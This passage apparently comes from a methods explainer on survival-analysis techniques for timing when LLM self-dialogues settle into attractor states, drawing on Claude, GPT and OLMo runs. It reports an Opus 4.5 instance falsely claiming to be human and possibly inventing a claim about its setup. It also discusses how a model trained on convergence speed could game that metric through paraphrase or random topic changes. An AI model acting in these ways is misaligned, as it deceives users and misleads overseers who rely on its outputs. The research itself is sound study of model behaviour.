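| 22 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |

The median arrival turn is the first turn at which this share is one half or less, here turn 20. It is later than the mean of 17.3 because the unfinished runs count as late arrivals, though how late is unknown. The median would still be 20 with the 60-turn horizon, but with the 18-turn horizon the share would never fall to one half, and the researcher could say only that the median is later than turn 18. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a survival analysis of conversations under adversarial pressure, marks such lower limits with a plus sign, as in "7.8+" rounds.

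*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a median that can easily mislead. At each of 20 steps, a model chose between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. The reported median time is 17 steps, although in 82.4% of the runs the model never took the small reward. The Kaplan-Meier median must therefore lie beyond step 20, so 17 can't be the step by which the model had taken the small reward in half of the runs.

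They also report the restricted mean, the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to the horizon, which is useful when fewer than half of the runs arrive. In the ten-run example it is 21.6, so on average 21.6 of a run's first 30 turns pass before it arrives. The restricted mean still depends on the horizon, but it includes the unfinished runs, and researchers can compare it between models with the same horizon.

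The persistence rule affects when an unfinished run is censored. If arrival means the start of a three-turn stay, an arrival at turn 29 or 30 can't be confirmed in a run that stops at turn 30, so the researcher should censor that run at turn 28. This doesn't change the example, since no run arrives after turn 22.

Arrival turns can also be uncertain at the start of a conversation. If a judge labels the first 14-message window as spiritual bliss, the conversation may have arrived at any point in its first seven turns. Clark and colleagues call a time left-censored when a state is already present but its beginning is unknown. The formula above doesn't cover such cases, so the researcher needs either another method or a judge that labels the early messages individually.

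### Conversations that the models end

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that censored runs would have settled at the same rate as the runs that continued. The three runs that stopped at turn 30 meet this condition, because the experimenter chose that limit in advance. A run that stops because of a network failure probably meets it too. A run that stops because its transcript has grown too long for the model may not, since conversations with long messages could settle at a different rate.

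A conversation that the models end themselves is a different case, because it cannot arrive later. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, call an event that rules out the event of interest a competing risk. To estimate how many runs arrive, they recommend the cumulative incidence. The Kaplan-Meier estimate would be too high. The cumulative incidence is

$$\hat F(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} \hat S_{\text{both}}(t_i^-)\,\frac{d_i}{n_i},$$

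where $\hat S_{\text{both}}(t_i^-)$ is the share of runs that have neither arrived nor ended before turn $t_i$. In the example, this share is 0.9 just before turn 12, and one of the nine waiting runs arrives, which adds 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.1. Each of the other five arrivals also adds 0.1, so 60% of the runs arrive by turn 30. This is simply the six arrivals divided by the ten runs.

If the early ending is censored instead, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 1 − 0.33, or 67%. The run that ended at turn 7 drops out of the calculation, leaving six arrivals among nine runs. In effect, the method assumes that this run had the same two-in-three chance of arriving as the others. If the models had ended it at turn 19, it would have counted as still waiting at the first four arrivals, and the estimate would be 64%.

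The 60% is the share of conversations that reach the attractor state when the models are free to end them. The 67% is an estimate of what that share would be if the models couldn't end them, which corresponds to what *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes as an ideal world without the other events. The estimate is correct only if the runs that end early are otherwise like those that continue, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that researchers can't use the data to test this kind of independence.

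There is good reason to doubt it for Claude, because the instances that ended their conversations after about seven turns had usually already thanked each other profusely. Those conversations may have been closer to spiritual bliss than others at the same turn, or heading for a farewell loop.

With self-dialogues, however, a researcher can copy the transcript just before it ends, as in an escape test, remove the option to leave, and let the copy continue. Comparing these continuations with runs that never had the option would show how far the assumption is wrong.

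The choice can also affect the median. In the example, the median arrival is at turn 20 under either method. Suppose the models had also ended one of the three unfinished runs at turn 7. If both endings are censored, eight runs are waiting at turn 12 and the Kaplan-Meier median falls to 18, although no arrival has changed. The median from the cumulative incidence stays at 20.

Here 60% of the runs have arrived, and the other 40% consist of three unfinished runs and one that ended without arriving. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains that such a remainder includes cases that had the competing event first, so a study should report the unfinished and ended runs separately.

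### Turns, messages or tokens

All of these calculations work on any clock that moves forward, but the choice of clock can change which run arrives first. Suppose run A has messages of 300 tokens and reaches the attractor state at the start of turn 11, after 6,000 tokens. Run B has messages of 100 tokens and arrives at the start of turn 16, after 3,000 tokens. Run A arrives five turns earlier than run B, but after twice as much text.

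The turn and token clocks differ even more after arrival. If the copies in run A then exchange single emoji of two tokens each, the remaining 20 turns contain only 80 tokens, about a quarter of one earlier message. The run would easily meet a persistence rule of three turns, but it would not meet a rule of 500 tokens before the horizon.

For the persistence rule, it is better to count turns than tokens, because each new message is another chance for the model to break the pattern, however short the last one was. Twenty turns of emoji without an exit include 40 such chances, since each copy writes one message per turn. Tokens are more useful for measuring computing costs or the length of the transcript. A good compromise is to report both the arrival turn and the number of tokens up to that point.

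A token clock also creates a censoring problem if every run stops after a fixed number of turns. A run with short messages has few tokens by turn 30, so it is censored early on the token clock. If it had arrived, it would probably have done so after few tokens too. Censoring time is then related to arrival time, which can bias the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Stopping every run at the same number of tokens avoids this, but it also requires a limit on turns, because a conversation with four tokens per turn would take 1,500 turns to produce 6,000 tokens.

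Counting messages instead of turns is useful when the two copies change their behavior at different times. If one copy starts writing mantras at message 15 and the other follows at message 18, the researcher has to decide whether a turn counts when only one of its two messages fits. The arrival turn is 9 if both messages must fit and 8 if one is enough. It also depends on where the count starts. Bogdanov and colleagues number their 20 steps from 0 to 19, so their step 12 would be turn 13 in a study that starts at 1.

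### How certain the median is

A median from a few runs can be far from the true one. A simple interval requires only counting. Of the ten runs, nine continued past turn 7. Each has an even chance of arriving before or after the true median, so the probability that at most one of the nine arrives before it is

$$\frac{1+9}{2^9} \approx 0.02.$$

The true median is therefore unlikely to lie before the second-earliest arrival, at turn 15, or, by the same argument, after the second-latest. The second-latest run had not arrived by turn 30, so the 96% interval goes from turn 15 to some unknown turn after the horizon. Like the Kaplan-Meier median, the interval treats the early ending as censored.

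Statistical software usually calculates limits around the Kaplan-Meier curve and includes every turn at which those limits contain one half. The most common formula for the variance, known as Greenwood's, is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\big(\hat S(t)\big) = \hat S(t)^2 \sum_{t_i \le t} \frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i-d_i)}.$$

At turn 15, Greenwood's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.78 ± 0.27 for the share of conversations that have not yet arrived. The lower limit, 0.51, is just above 0.5, so the interval for the median excludes turn 15 and begins at turn 17. Calculating the limits on a log-log scale, another common method, gives an interval that begins at turn 12. Neither interval has an upper end. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* cautions that Greenwood's formula underestimates the variance, and *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the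 Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* adds that small samples and heavy censoring make the estimate itself less reliable. The wider interval, from turn 12, is safer to report here.

Adding runs can give the interval an upper end. With 40 runs in the same proportions as the example, the counting method would still give no upper end, but with 50 the interval would be turns 18 to 22. A longer horizon could also provide an upper end, because the unfinished runs might arrive.

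With five runs per model, as in the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, the range from the earliest arrival turn to the latest contains the true median only 94% of the time. That range can still be narrow if the runs behave alike. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that most models' runs followed similar paths through the embedding space, but the runs of GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 each followed a different path. Models like these two need more runs for an equally precise estimate of the median.

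The usual confidence limits on a plot of the whole curve are also valid for only one turn at a time. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports that, in simulations with samples of 200, the true curve went outside the 95% limits at some point in 61% of the trials. Limits meant to hold for the entire curve at once need to be wider.

Two models can be compared with the logrank test, which Clark and colleagues recommend over checking whether the intervals for the medians overlap. The test goes through the arrival turns and compares the number of arrivals in each group with the number expected if the groups did not differ. Chen and Zhang (2016) found in *Comparing survival curves based on medians* that existing tests of the medians themselves generally gave too many false positives, especially in small samples. They propose a new test that avoided this in their simulations.

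## How far the count moves when the definition changes

A change of criterion can move an arrival turn by most of the length of a run. Suppose that two copies of a model talk for 30 turns:

- **Turns 1–2:** greetings
- **Turns 3–9:** consciousness
- **Turns 10–13:** gratitude
- **Turn 14:** a single turn of spiritual language
- **Turns 15–16:** philosophy again
- **Turns 17–24:** spiritual prose
- **Turns 25–30:** near-identical strings of symbols

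This invented run follows the order that Kyle Fish described to Asterisk, from consciousness through gratitude to bliss. In the table below, symbols count as spiritual, and a low distance means that a turn's text is nearly the same as the previous turn's.

| Criterion | Turn recorded |
|---|---|
| First talk of consciousness | 3 |
| First profuse thanks | 10 |
| First spiritual label | 14 |
| Middle of the first seven-turn window that is mostly spiritual | 16 |
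| Start of the first spiritual stay of four turns | 17 |
| Last entry into spiritual or symbolic content | 17 |
| Confirmation of the four-turn stay | 20 |
| Last entry into an end region taken from longer runs | 25 |
| Start of three low distances in a row | 26 |
| Confirmation of the three low distances | 28 |

The count is 3 or 14 depending on which theme the researcher chooses. At turn 3, this run takes up the subject that nearly all of Anthropic's 2025 conversations took up early. Its first spiritual sentence comes 11 turns later, at turn 14.

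The move from 14 to 17 comes from the persistence rule, which ignores the single spiritual turn at 14. That turn can still affect the result when a judge labels windows of turns. Suppose the judge labels a seven-turn window spiritual when at least four of its turns are. The first such window covers turns 13 to 19, because turns 14, 17, 18 and 19 are spiritual. If turn 14 weren't spiritual, the first such window would cover turns 14 to 20, and its middle would be turn 17 instead of 16.

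The same stay starts at turn 17 and is confirmed at turn 20. The last entry is also turn 17, but only because the conversation never leaves again. If the copies discussed train timetables in turn 29 and returned to symbols in turn 30, the last entry would move to turn 30, while the start of the stay would remain turn 17.

The largest gap among the criteria for bliss is between a settled theme, reached at turn 17, and settled wording, reached at turn 26. The copies write spiritual prose for eight turns before they begin to repeat themselves, and turn 25 doesn't count as a repeat because turn 24 was still prose. The end-region criterion gives turn 25 if the model's longer runs stay in symbols, so that an experimenter who defines the region from turns 31 to 60 finds only symbols there.

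If only prose counts as spiritual, the last entry disappears because the run ends in symbols. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026, when it gave exchanges of single emoji their own category.

The table has no row for an absorbing state, because 13 turns without an exit can't show that the conversation would never leave.

### Longer and shorter persistence rules

The same run shows which dates depend on the length of the persistence rule. Each entry is the start of the first stay that is long enough:

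| Turns in a row required | Spiritual prose or symbols | Spiritual prose only | Low distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| 2 to 5 | 17 | 17 | 26 |
| 6 to 8 | 17 | 17 | none |
| 9 to 14 | 17 | none | none |
| 15 or more | none | none | none |

Any rule from two to five turns gives the same starts, but each turn added to the rule delays confirmation by one turn. Beyond five turns, the repetition criterion is not met because only five low distances fit before the horizon. A longer run might have met it.

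Allowing short interruptions has the opposite effect. If a stay can include up to two consecutive turns off the theme, turns 15 and 16 no longer count as an exit, and the stay begins at turn 14.

### Thirty-turn runs across many models

The LessWrong study by aryaj and colleagues shows how much end states differ between models. In February 2026 they ran 30-turn self-dialogues with GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, several Claude and Gemini models, and some openly released models. They reported using the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They tried five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and found that each model's pattern was roughly consistent across them.

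GPT-5.2 built systems, and Grok drifted into what the post calls "word salad". In another pattern, the models began with a big question, turned it into a governance framework and then refined the procedures endlessly. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

The study describes patterns more than it dates them, but some of its figures allow a rough estimate of when they began. In one pattern, the instances moved from concrete topics to "techno-spiritual jazz" and repeated short farewells such as "Until then" for about the last 12 turns, so the farewells must have begun around turn 19. The spiritual language came earlier, so a criterion based on theme would give an earlier date than one based on repetition. In another pattern, which started from the experience of being an AI, goodbyes took up 30–50% of the turns. If those turns were all at the end, the goodbyes began between turns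 16 and 22.

A variation on the GPT-5.2 runs shows the effect of definition more directly. The researchers wrote nine rules that banned the model's usual habits, including protocols, version numbers, code and decision trees. The conversation began with ordinary remarks about busy days that all feel alike. By turn 22, one instance was asking the other to pick two words from a menu to determine a single ten-minute task. A judge that looks for system design would probably count the conversation as having reached the attractor by then. A word list built from GPT-5.2's usual vocabulary might not, because the rules had banned much of it.

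One reader objected that the five openings all sounded "vaguely hippie-ish" and might encourage spiritual endings. The authors had worried about this too, but GPT-5.2 still showed a similar pattern in the run that opened with climbing, and they expected the attractors to be only somewhat sensitive to prompts. When the climbing topic was combined with the nine rules, however, three runs stayed on climbing. In those runs, the instances analysed falls with the step-by-step precision that GPT-5.2 usually gives to protocols. The three runs therefore count as reaching the attractor state if it is defined by style, but not if it is defined by subject.

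### Walls's objections

Wyatt Walls raised two objections in the comments that affect how to date the Opus 4.5 runs.

Walls first asked whether those runs had really used the stated system prompt. The instances seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AIs immediately, which Claude models often struggle to do when nobody has told them. The code also contained an unused alternative prompt, and he suspected that the researchers had run that one by mistake. Their reply answered his other questions but not this one. It did include a new answer from Opus 4.5, which claimed that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". This fits Walls's suspicion, though the model could have made it up, since it was also claiming to be human at the time.

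A mix-up would matter for any comparison of how quickly models settle, because the instances in Zhang's runs first had to work out who they were talking to. If a prompt let Opus 4.5 skip those turns, it would appear to settle faster because of the prompt rather than the model.

Walls's other objection concerned the run in which an instance claimed to have been a human facilitator. He noticed that its message began with the marker that opens a user's turn in Anthropic's chat format. He thought the word "complete" in the preceding text had led the model to continue the transcript as a document. He considered this a slip close to the turn limit and saw no sign that the conversation would have stayed in that state.

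The researchers found the explanation about the marker plausible and said they had seen the claim only once, in a small number of runs. They had also run what was in effect a small escape test by giving the transcript back to Opus 4.5. When they asked the leading question of whether it had been human all along, it said yes, but when they asked it to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said Claude.

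Under a first-entry rule, which counts a state as soon as it appears, the run reached a "secretly human" state. Under a persistence rule, which requires the state to last, it may have appeared too close to the end of the run to qualify. The run should then count as censored for that state, because it ended too soon to tell whether the state would last. The state appeared only once, so it also fails the basic test for an attractor, which is that runs from different openings end the same way.

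### A transcript that several criteria can date

The public web page *Infinite Backrooms* prints a complete conversation of 67 numbered messages between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The two models are not identical copies, so this isn't a self-dialogue in the strict sense. The opening prompt also told them that they were "like AI siblings" and suggested that they explore what it is like to be different models. But the numbering makes it possible to apply several criteria to the same text:

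| Criterion | Message | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| First use of "consciousness" | 6 | 3 |
| First thanks | 20 | 10 |
| First use of "sacred" | 21 | 11 |
| Three spiritual turns in a row, confirmed | 26 | 13 |
| First turn with two messages under 25 words | 35 | 18 |
| First description of shared silence | 47 | 24 |
| First exact repeat of the previous message | 64 | 32 |
| Three near-identical pairs in a row | never | none |

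The page counts each message as a turn, so a reader who uses its numbers unchanged would place the word "sacred" at turn 21 instead of turn 11.

In the spiritual stay, messages 21 to 26, the models call their encounter sacred, eternal, luminous and a form of grace. If a judge counts all of this as spiritual, the stay lasts exactly three turns, just long enough to meet a three-turn rule. In message 27, Sonnet says it needs to "step back from the intensity of this moment" and doubts that it will remember anything. Opus agrees, and the two joke about how seriously they had taken themselves. A program that stopped the run as soon as the rule was met would have stopped at message 26, and the saved conversation would have seemed to end in bliss.

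With a four-turn rule, the stay that begins in turn 11 no longer counts. The next candidate begins around message 53, in turn 27. From there on, every message is an attempt to end the conversation, often with words such as "stillness" and "peace". If the judge accepts these endings as spiritual, adding one turn to the persistence rule moves the arrival from turn 11 to turn 27; otherwise they are treated as farewells and there is no arrival. In the invented run, the choice between three and four turns made no difference.

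The other criteria also pick out temporary states. The short farewells at messages 35 and 36 are followed by a long review of the conversation in message 37. After two messages about contented silence, message 49 begins another review. New sentences follow even the exact repeat of three words and a sparkle emoji at message 64, although an exact repeat looks like the strongest evidence of settling. The final message of the conversation is again a full paragraph.

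Sonnet wrote the messages that ended the spiritual stretch and the silence. In Anthropic's self-dialogues, Opus 4.1 often ended in bliss and the 4.5 generation never did, so two copies of Opus 4.1 might not have left either state. One transcript isn't enough to establish this, and the opening prompt may have mattered as much as the choice of models.

The page also divides the conversation into six phases. The first five contain exactly 11 messages each and the last contains 12, so somebody apparently cut the transcript into equal parts and then summarised each one. The boundaries therefore probably don't mark when the conversation changed. The third phase, for example, begins at message 23, two messages after the word "sacred", and contains both the emotional climax and the retreat from it.

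### When a change of definition reverses a ranking

Researchers can choose whichever criterion is easiest to measure and still rank the models correctly if switching criteria delays every model by the same number of turns. For example, recording a three-turn stay at its third turn instead of its first adds two turns to every arrival. Counting messages instead of turns roughly doubles every arrival time, which also preserves the order. Either change can reverse a ranking only if it pushes some arrivals past the horizon.

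Most other changes delay some runs more than others. Let $T_1$ be a run's arrival turn under one criterion, $T_2$ its arrival turn under another, and $L = T_2 - T_1$ the lag between them. If run A arrives $D$ turns before run B under criterion 1, then

$$T_2(B) - T_2(A) = D + L_B - L_A.$$

The order reverses when A's lag exceeds B's by more than $D$. Suppose A becomes spiritual at turn 8 and starts repeating itself at turn 26, while B becomes spiritual at turn 14 and starts repeating itself at turn 17. A is six turns ahead on theme but nine turns behind on repetition, because its lag is 18 turns and B's is only 3.

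A longer persistence rule can also change which run reaches the state first, if one run visits it briefly early on. For example, if run A is spiritual at turn 5 only and then from turn 20 onward, and run B is spiritual from turn 10 onward, A comes first under a one-turn rule and B comes first under a three-turn rule.

Two criteria give fully opposite results when each run meets only one of them. Some of OLMo's self-dialogues come close to this. At an early training stage, the instances locked into empty phrases of assistance and thanks somewhere between turns 2 and 11, according to aryaj and colleagues. A repetition threshold would place them among the fastest models in the study to reach an attractor, whereas a test for spiritual bliss would not count them at all. Similarly, when Maiti and colleagues ran exchanges between base models, both models repeated each other's last output from the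 start of a loop until the end, with no spiritual theme in the examples. A conversation that reaches cosmic unity at turn 12 and keeps finding new words for it would pass the spiritual bliss test but not the repetition threshold.

Changing the definition can also change which of two Claude models reaches an attractor state first. In Zhang's runs, two instances of Sonnet 4.0 repeated nearly the same pair of sentences for dozens of turns, one saying that it had no new questions and the other that it would leave it there. Opus 4.6 took much longer to get stuck. One pair debated for more than 20 exchanges whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and eventually wrote a screenplay about a man finding a hot dog. Under a repetition threshold, Sonnet 4.0 would reach the attractor state first. But Opus 4.6 began to address the human behind the experiment within a handful of turns, which no Sonnet model did.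 If the attractor state is defined as talk about the experiment itself, only Opus 4.6 reaches it.

Defining the settled state by the role an instance plays gives yet another starting point. In one Sonnet 4.0 run, an instance stopped claiming to be Claude after two exchanges and played a human user for the rest of the conversation, asking for advice on working from home and complaining about household chores. A judge that labels roles would place the start of the settled state in the first few turns, even though the subject was still changing.

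The definition also affects how models compare when results are given as shares of conversations. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that consciousness was the main topic about twice as often for Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4. But the word "consciousness" appeared in all of Opus 4's transcripts in 2025, so Sonnet 4 could at most tie with Opus 4 if we counted every conversation that contains the word.

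A measure of how much a model repeats itself may also disagree with a measure of how soon it starts. Another commenter on the LessWrong post compressed each file of conversations and divided its original size by its compressed size. The ratio was 57 for Trinity Large, an openly released model, and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. Trinity's file therefore contained far more repetition, but the ratio doesn't measure when the repetition began. Two files from Grok 4.1 Fast gave ratios of 12.5 and 15.5, one below and one above the 15.3 for Qwen3 235B. So even under a fixed definition, the order of models with similar ratios can depend on which batch of runs a researcher uses.

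### Convergence speed as a training signal

Another comment on the LessWrong post proposed using the arrival turn to monitor training. Developers would run self-dialogues at regular intervals during training and record how many turns the model takes to reach a "degenerate attractor". A model that takes longer would have more "coherent diversity" left, and developers could adjust the training settings if the number of turns fell. The test would take little compute, since five runs of 30 turns require only 300 messages per checkpoint.

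Developers would have to decide what counts as degenerate, and the results for OLMo's checkpoints depend heavily on that decision. If it means verbatim repetition, the checkpoints that exchange empty politeness are the worst, and the next stage of training, which teaches the model from comparisons between better and worse answers, brings a large improvement. If it means a drift into contemplative near-silence, the polite checkpoints get the best possible score because they never drift that way. A developer who tracked only this drift would therefore prefer a model that repeats its offer of help for 20 turns. They would see a problem only late in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful outputs. By step 2,300, four out of five runs had turned into what aryaj and colleagues call "pure zen".

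The signal is riskier to use when training rewards the model for reaching an attractor state later. If the threshold is based on repetition, the model's easiest way to improve may be to say the same thing in new words. OLMo's farewells about harbours and tides already do this, and they would count as diverse. A model could also delay the attractor state by changing the subject at random. The proposal asks for coherent diversity, so the developers would need a separate measure of coherence to catch this.

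A conversation may also reach an attractor state quickly for a harmless reason. In Zhang's runs, the two instances of Sonnet 4.5 soon recognised that their conversation was unproductive and agreed to end it, but the program gave them no way to stop. Recognising when a conversation is over is useful, but the proposed signal would count it as a loss of diversity. Developers could avoid this by letting the instances stop and reporting those endings separately.

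Comparing checkpoints would only work if the set-up stayed the same. Zhang found that conversations settled faster when the instances had tools for ending the loop, even though they almost never used them. He gives no turn counts, and some of these runs also had a system prompt that pressed the models to finish, so the size and cause of the effect are unclear. But a developer who added such a tool between two checkpoints could mistake its effect for a change in the model.

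The signal also can't distinguish between two checkpoints when every run is censored at the horizon. If all five runs of each checkpoint are censored at turn 30, for example, the developers would need longer runs to tell which checkpoint is more diverse.

The proposal also assumes that conversations between different models become more complex before they converge, and that two copies of one model degenerate quickly. The evidence is mixed. In the LessWrong study, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it, but they still ended by copying each other's lines of symbols. Ko and Geiping found that mixed pairs usually end between the regions where each model ends when talking to its own copy, but this doesn't show how fast they get there. In Maiti and colleagues' experiment, most exchanges between two different models collapsed into repetition within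 25 turns.

Developers could still use the arrival turn as a warning sign. If the median turn at which verbatim repetition starts falls from beyond 30 to 8 between two checkpoints, with the same prompts and settings, something in the model has probably changed. Reading five transcripts would show whether the change matters.
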